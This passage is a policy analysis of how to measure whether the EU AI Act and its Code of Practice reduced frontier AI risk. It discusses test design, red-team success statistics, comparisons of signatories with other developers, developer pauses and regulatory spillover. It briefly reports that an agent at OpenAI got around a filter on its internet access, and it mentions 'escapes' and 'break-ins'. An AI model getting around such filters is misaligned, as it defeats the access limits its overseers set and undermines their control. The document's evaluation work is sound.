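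Under the Code, evaluators should be able to see things such as the model's internal activations and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. This is more access than an ordinary level 1 audit provides. But the requirement covers only the model, so an evaluator could meet it without interviewing the company's staff or checking how managers decided to launch.

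An evaluator must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory and free to reach its own conclusions. A firm that earns 5% of its income from Tern's developer is probably independent and one that earns 60% probably isn't, but the Code doesn't set a numerical limit. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmark in other industries is 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees.

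The tests must have internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test conditions, and external validity, meaning it is a fair guide to behaviour outside them. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) adds two further requirements from the Code, that evaluations target specific risk scenarios and match the way people are expected to use the model, and notes that the results of lighter tests determine when a signatory has to run more extensive ones. These are good standards for judging one model, but they don't require two developers to use the same test, or one developer to repeat last year's. Even full compliance might therefore not produce figures that anyone could compare over time.

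### A measurement that could show a trend

To find out whether models have become safer since enforcement began, testers would have to measure old and new models in the same way. They would need a private set of test items for each of the four risks, since developers could train on a public one. They would also need to use the same kinds of access and the same tools, and give the people trying to get past the safeguards the same number of hours and attempts. Otherwise, a newer model might appear safer only because those people had less time.

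Testers should evaluate each model twice, once as sold and once with as few safeguards as possible. The stripped version shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the version on sale shows how often they fail. Suppose that in mid-2026 a typical stripped model can complete 40% of a set of attack tasks, and testers get past the safeguards of the version on sale in 30% of attempts. If the two rates are independent, 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of attempts succeed. Two years later, the rates are 90% and 10%, so 9% of attempts succeed. The safeguards fail a third as often, but the risk per attempt has fallen by only a quarter. If the safeguards had failed in 15% of attempts, the risk would have risen to 13.5%.

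The number of attempts matters too. If the success rate falls from 30% to 20%, with 100 attempts in each test, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point fall is about 12 points, so there may have been no improvement. With 400 attempts in each test, the margin is about 6 points. Testers would also have to cover most of the models on sale, including the weakest, because a fall in one model's rate is weak evidence about the others.

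No set of test items will stay useful forever. Vanschoren suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months, which would keep them relevant but make scores from before and after an update hard to compare. Testers could solve this by running the old and new sets on the same models at each update. If success rates are 5 points higher on the new set, testers know that the difference comes from the change of test, not from the models.

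The baseline should start before August 2025, when the duties began to apply, because developers may have prepared for enforcement long before it started. A decline that began in 2024 and continued at the same pace would suggest that enforcement added little. A sharper fall after August 2026 would be stronger evidence of an effect, especially if it occurred in the risks that the AI Office had asked about.

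Researchers can test old downloadable models at any time, as they did for the index with Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. They can test other old models only if the developer has kept a working copy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, but researchers can't use those records to test whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. The AI Office could ask developers now to preserve the models they were selling in mid-2026 and the classifiers that protected them, then test the models and classifiers together later on the secure machines the Commission is planning.

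## Comparing developers and jurisdictions

A sharp fall in success rates after August 2026 wouldn't by itself show that the Act had caused it. Researchers usually settle such questions by comparing companies that a law covers with similar companies that it doesn't, as Bennear did with American factories. Few such comparisons are possible for frontier AI, because many developers were already taking some of the measures in the Code of Practice, the Act also binds developers that didn't sign the Code, and other governments have been making demands of the same companies.

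### What developers did before the Code

Much of the Code describes practices that already existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares the third draft of the safety chapter with safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's measures, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages.

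An evaluator who credited the Act with every measure that developers fulfil in 2028 would therefore overstate its effect. But the study doesn't show that developers already complied. A relevant passage can describe something a company did once or hopes to do, and five companies out of more than a dozen may be a minority. The final Code also differs from the third draft.

Developers also contributed to the Code's text. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) mentions more than ten workshops where the drafters heard developers' views. Where a developer's practice matches the Code, the developer may have influenced the Code rather than the other way around.

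Rules that codify existing practice can still lower risk, because a company may otherwise abandon it. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause since 2024. If the Act prevented a similar retreat on outside testing, their testing would appear unchanged. The right comparison is with what developers would be doing now without the Act, which may be less than they did in 2025.

The Code can also require more over time, because signatories must meet the "state of the art" in safety, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) note in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. When one developer invents a better test, the others may eventually have to adopt it. The Act's effect should therefore show up mainly among slower signatories, since the leaders set the standard.

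In August 2025, Campos predicted what the Code would change by mid-2026. He roughly guessed that signatories would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by then. The forecast helps with attribution because he made it before the results were known.

| Predicted change | Practice in 2025, according to Campos | What outsiders could see in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories cover the same four risks | Companies picked their own | Google DeepMind and Anthropic have added manipulation, Anthropic outside its main policy |
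| Developers describe concrete scenarios of harm | Almost none did so publicly, except Meta | Meta has added detail, but it hasn't signed |
| Developers estimate the size of each risk, at least roughly | None did so publicly | Some frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, and any estimates may be confidential |
| Developers finish their tests before release | Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card | Release dates and system cards, but not when the tests took place |
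| Developers protect models against theft by insiders | Anthropic had just narrowed its standard to exclude this | Very little, since companies rarely disclose their security |

Campos doubted that the security measures would be ready in time, and he expected public summaries to leave out the risk estimates. So the changes that would matter most are among the hardest for outsiders to check.

Early progress seems to have been slow. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' current frameworks with the final Code. OpenAI's framework dated from April and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was finished. Only Google DeepMind and xAI had published new versions since the duties began in August. OpenAI may have waited for the enforcement date. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that on about 31 July 2026, two days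 before the AI Office could impose fines, the company explained how its work fits the Code. The timing suggests that OpenAI was paying attention to the deadline, but the explanation could describe practices that were years old.

### Signatories and the rest

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's list. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for frontier models, and the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of developers. xAI signed only that chapter, so it counts as a signatory for frontier risk. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

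De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti fatti* that Meta has accepted an EU code of practice. That code deals with labelling text and images made by AI, so Meta's acceptance is not evidence that it also accepts EU oversight of frontier risk.

Two studies have compared how much signatories and other developers disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies' openness, signatories scored on average 11.2 points higher than the five developers that hadn't signed. Most of the gap came from disclosures about what happens to a model after release. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, signatories' models scored only slightly higher than the others (27.6 versus 26.3).

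The overall gap in *MÖVE* is small, but the gaps on individual topics are larger and go in both directions. Signatories' models scored 63% on information about use and deployment, compared with 47% for the others. They scored lower on computing and energy (6% against 17%) and on training data. *MÖVE* plausibly suggests that this is because more of the other developers publish their models' weights, which is hard to do without also describing the model.

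Neither study can show that signing made a company more open. Customers want to know how to use a model, so developers have a commercial reason to publish that information whether they sign or not. Signatories may also have been more cooperative to begin with. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that the White House was urging Meta in June 2026 to join a voluntary American programme that reviews new models. OpenAI and Google were already taking part. Meta had thus stayed out of voluntary schemes in both the EU and the US, so its differences from the signatories may come from its general attitude to outside scrutiny.

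### What the change in grades can show

Comparing changes instead of levels removes any difference between companies that stays constant. This method is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (signatories' change) − (other developers' change)

If signatories improve by 10 points and other developers by 6, the estimated effect of signing is 4 points. Researchers have to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed.

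One can try the method using the grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Developer | Signed the safety chapter | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | Yes, but no other chapter | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
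| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | 0.33 | Unknown |
| Meta | No | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Alibaba | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Z.ai | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points across a grade boundary, so the lower grade is little evidence against the Code. Scores fell by 0.04 points on average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed the Code, and by 0.17 for the four developers that hadn't. The estimated effect of signing is therefore −0.04 − (−0.17) = +0.13 points, a small improvement.

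That estimate depends almost entirely on which companies go into each group:

| Signatories | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek | +0.13 |
| The same three and xAI | Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek | +0.01 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta only | −0.26 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek | +0.26 |

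Chance could easily produce the +0.13. There are 35 ways to pick three "signatories" from the seven companies in the first row, and 10 of them give an estimate at least as high. Even the clearest possible result, with all three real signatories improving more than the other four companies, would be only fairly strong evidence, because a random pick would match it one time in 35, or about 3% of the time.

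Replacing the overall scores with the letter grades for safety frameworks alone also changes the first comparison, from +0.13 to about −0.24. This is partly because Alibaba's framework grade rose from F to D-, although it still hasn't published a framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes this grade largely to Chinese regulation.

Mistral signed the whole Code and has its headquarters in the EU, yet it came last with an F. The institute calls this "European dissonance". But Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so the grade partly measures how little it discloses. xAI didn't answer either, for the first time since the index began, which may have contributed to its fall.

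### Why no comparison group is untouched

The index would be badly timed for this comparison even if it covered a hundred companies. Its "before" edition came out in December 2025, four months after the duties began and after the main developers had signed. The institute collected evidence for the "after" edition by early June 2026, two months before enforcement. At best, the comparison could detect the effect of a few months of duties that nobody could yet enforce.

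The Act binds both Google and Meta, so comparing them can estimate the effect of signing the Code but not the effect of the Act. Meta might be under more pressure than the signatories, since it can't rely on the Code to show that it complies. Campos thought the AI Office could fine Meta within 12 to 18 months if Meta resisted. Meta's large revision of its framework, which added 57 commitments, could be a response to the Act even though Meta rejected the Code.

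Other governments were influencing both groups over the same period. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. The AI Office has not publicly taken any step that strong. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, between the two editions of the index. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes Chinese and G7 frameworks that, like the Code, push developers towards more standard ways of testing models and reporting incidents. It also finds that evidence on whether such practices work in the real world remains limited.

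Researchers could follow one requirement that only the EU imposes, instead of comparing whole companies. A good candidate concerns "marginal risk" clauses, which the AI Office met the signatories to discuss in July 2026. These clauses let a developer accept a danger because its model adds little to the risk from models already available. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade press, reports that the AI Office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

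This demand runs against the signatories' commercial interests and has a clear date. If they tightened their clauses over the following year while Meta kept similar ones, the Act would be the most likely explanation. If no company changed its clauses, that would be evidence that the AI Office's interpretation has little influence. The comparison would still involve few companies, but it would exclude many of the other causes that can affect an overall grade.

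### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused work

The most dramatic changes of 2026 were pauses in training and evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got around a filter on its internet access.

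The timing makes it unlikely that the AI Office's requests caused these decisions. OpenAI announced its August pause six days before the office sent its first requests, and the September pause came more than six weeks before the office asked about specific incidents. Anthropic made its announcement a week after the August requests, but its break-ins had already been public for a month.

The threat of fines could still have contributed to the pauses. The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August, between the discovery of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's announcement. But bad publicity, possible lawsuits and the fear of further escapes could have led to the pauses even without the Act.

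Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they supported the option of a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached heavy conditions, requiring several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, to stop at the same time and on terms others could verify. After the break-ins, each company stopped some work without waiting for anyone else. These pauses were shorter and narrower than the one they had discussed, but they suggest that developers can change their behaviour faster in response to an accident than on principle.

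Evidence that the Act made a difference might come from inside the companies. An email in which a lawyer recommends a pause because of Article 55 would be stronger evidence than any comparison of dates. The AI Office has asked both developers how they changed their practices after the incidents. It could also ask who proposed each change, when, and why.

### A compliance document with two ancestors

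Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main safety policy, and the wording suggests that it may derive from California's law. Zhu found that Anthropic promises in the framework to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. California's law requires a developer to publish its modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and Zhu describes Anthropic's language as almost identical.

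The dates also suggest that California's law was the main reason Anthropic published the document. Its changelog begins in December 2025, just before that law took effect and four months after the EU duties began. If the EU AI Act had been the main reason, Anthropic would more likely have published the document in August 2025 or waited until enforcement was close.

The changelog is better explained by the EU's rules than by California's, because the Code requires one and California doesn't. Anthropic's separate thresholds for harmful manipulation are also evidence of EU influence. Anthropic may have started with California's requirements and then added European ones.

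Outsiders can't confirm this. The changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can see what the company says it changed but can't compare the texts. If Anthropic restored the old versions, researchers could date each clause and see which law it followed.

### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

Some people outside the large companies have also responded to the Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act in public models, datasets and small applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. Two people classified the matches by hand and agreed on 96% of them.

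Owners mentioned the Act on 1,394 (0.033%) of about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where they describe their uploads. The share was even smaller among discussions and descriptions of edits.

This percentage may understate uptake. Most uploads are not general-purpose models, so the Act may require nothing of their owners. If, hypothetically, only one card in 1,000 had compliance to report, the 1,394 cards would be a third of the relevant ones. Owners can also comply without naming the law, and the study excluded cards that weren't in English. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still see a stark contrast with the GDPR, where statements about compliance are common.

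The content of the cards is more informative than their number. About 81% contain a statement on compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners declare that they comply, and others say that users are responsible for following the law. The researchers conclude that these statements focus on who is responsible rather than on how anyone has complied. Such statements are quick to write, and an owner could write the same one without having tested anything.

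The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, withdrew them and named the Act's upcoming requirements as one reason. Their statement is unusually direct evidence that the Act influenced the decision, but it is weak evidence about frontier risk because the models were old and the owners also wanted to simplify their product range.

Users have not become effective monitors either. The researchers found 15 discussions in which users alleged a violation of the Act. One person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three cases.

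### How EU rules spread to other countries

The Act could also reduce risk by changing laws or company practice outside the EU, an effect called spillover. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's version the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and expanded on it in a 2020 book. She distinguished a legal form, in which other governments copy EU rules, from a market form, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it.

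Bradford argued that the market form depends on five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must cover something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. And companies must find it impractical to make one product for the EU and another for everyone else.

Frontier AI meets this last condition only in part. Suppose a month of outside testing costs Tern's developer €1 million. The developer trains one model for the whole world, so the testing costs the same wherever it sells Tern. But a better classifier uses computing power on every request, so it costs more to run for more users. Suppose it costs €2 million a year for European users and another €8 million for everyone else. If maintaining a weaker version for other countries costs €3 million a year, the developer could save €5 million a year by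 giving only Europeans the better protection.

On these invented figures, the testing would spread but the classifier would not. A market effect should therefore appear first in work that a developer does once per model, such as tests and security. For documents, a developer can publish one framework for everyone or write a separate one for each regulator, as Anthropic has partly done.

Christoph wants the EU to make it easier for developers to prepare a single package for all regulators. If developers disclosed their test conditions in the standard form he proposes, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could decide whether an evaluation was good enough without repeating it. If every country designs its own form instead, developers will have to prepare a separate package for each.

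He expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer their own rules, even if they cost more, because those rules help build local expertise. The EU also lacks some of what it would need to export, including agreed methods for evaluating models.

### Whether American states copied the EU

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively) that resemble the Code in places. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of these laws next to the matching parts of the Code. The overlap doesn't show whether any of the rules were based on the others.

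California's SB 53 had sources other than the EU AI Act. In February 2024, before the Act had entered into force, a state senator introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that is ten times the EU's and also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 53 also relies on developers publishing information, whereas under the Code they send the most detailed documents to the regulator in confidence.

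New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code came out, although drafts of the Code had been public since 2024. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she presented it as building on California's framework. This is better evidence of borrowing between American states than of borrowing from the EU. For Illinois, the overlap the institute found could come from copying California, New York or the EU.

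The laws probably resemble one another largely because they draw on the same commitment by developers. At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, as some already had, and legislators in Brussels and Sacramento then wrote versions of that promise into law. The Act may still have made American legislators more confident that such duties were practical. A committee report that cited the Code as a model, or a clause on harmful manipulation that used the Code's wording, would be stronger evidence of a legal Brussels effect.

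### Withheld models and American resistance

Companies can also respond to strict rules by excluding European users. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a licence that does not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use them directly. Meta had announced a similar restriction in 2024 and blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, though its dispute with the EU at the time was mostly about privacy law. Campos mentions a similar notice on Meta's download page and doubts that the AI Office would accept it as a way to avoid the Act.

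A licence that bars Europeans from using a model does little to protect them from misuse. A criminal in any country can still download the model and attack a company in Lyon, while Europeans lose its legitimate uses. If more developers withheld their models from the EU, the AI Office would supervise fewer models and its statistics might improve, but the danger from abroad would stay the same.

The US government has resisted the spread of such rules at home and abroad. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU has also failed to persuade him to back a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU renewed its efforts in November 2026, after voters' worries about AI and data centres had helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen said that working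 with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

The Act's influence on another country's law is as hard to establish as its influence on a company. If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2027, European officials might claim it as a success for the Act, but the Hugging Face attack, the state laws and American voters would be competing explanations.

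### What spillover does to the evidence

Spillover shows that the Act has influence, but countries can copy a rule that doesn't work. Copying the Code would make people safer in more places if it made developers test their models better, but not if it mainly made them keep well-organised files. The number of countries with similar laws is therefore not evidence of the Act's effect on risk until someone has shown that the original reduces it.

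Spillover makes the Act's effect on signatories harder to measure, because it improves the comparison group too. Suppose all developers would have raised their score on some safety test by 2 points without the Act. The Act adds 8 points for signatories and, through spillover, 4 points for everyone else. Signatories then improve by 10 points and the others by 6. A difference-in-differences estimate would be 4 points, half of the true effect on signatories.

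The comparison can also overstate the Act's effect if developers save money by weakening safeguards outside the EU, because that makes the comparison group worse. Europeans might even be in more danger than before, since people abroad could use the models with weaker safeguards against them.

Comparing countries is also difficult, because the same few companies sell the same models almost everywhere. Researchers in Paris and New York could send a model the same dangerous requests. If it refused more of them in Paris, and the developer had no other reason to treat the two cities differently, the EU's rules would be a likely cause. If it refused equally often in both cities, the Act might have changed nothing, or it might have improved the model worldwide. To tell which, the researchers would need results for the same developer's models from before the Act applied.
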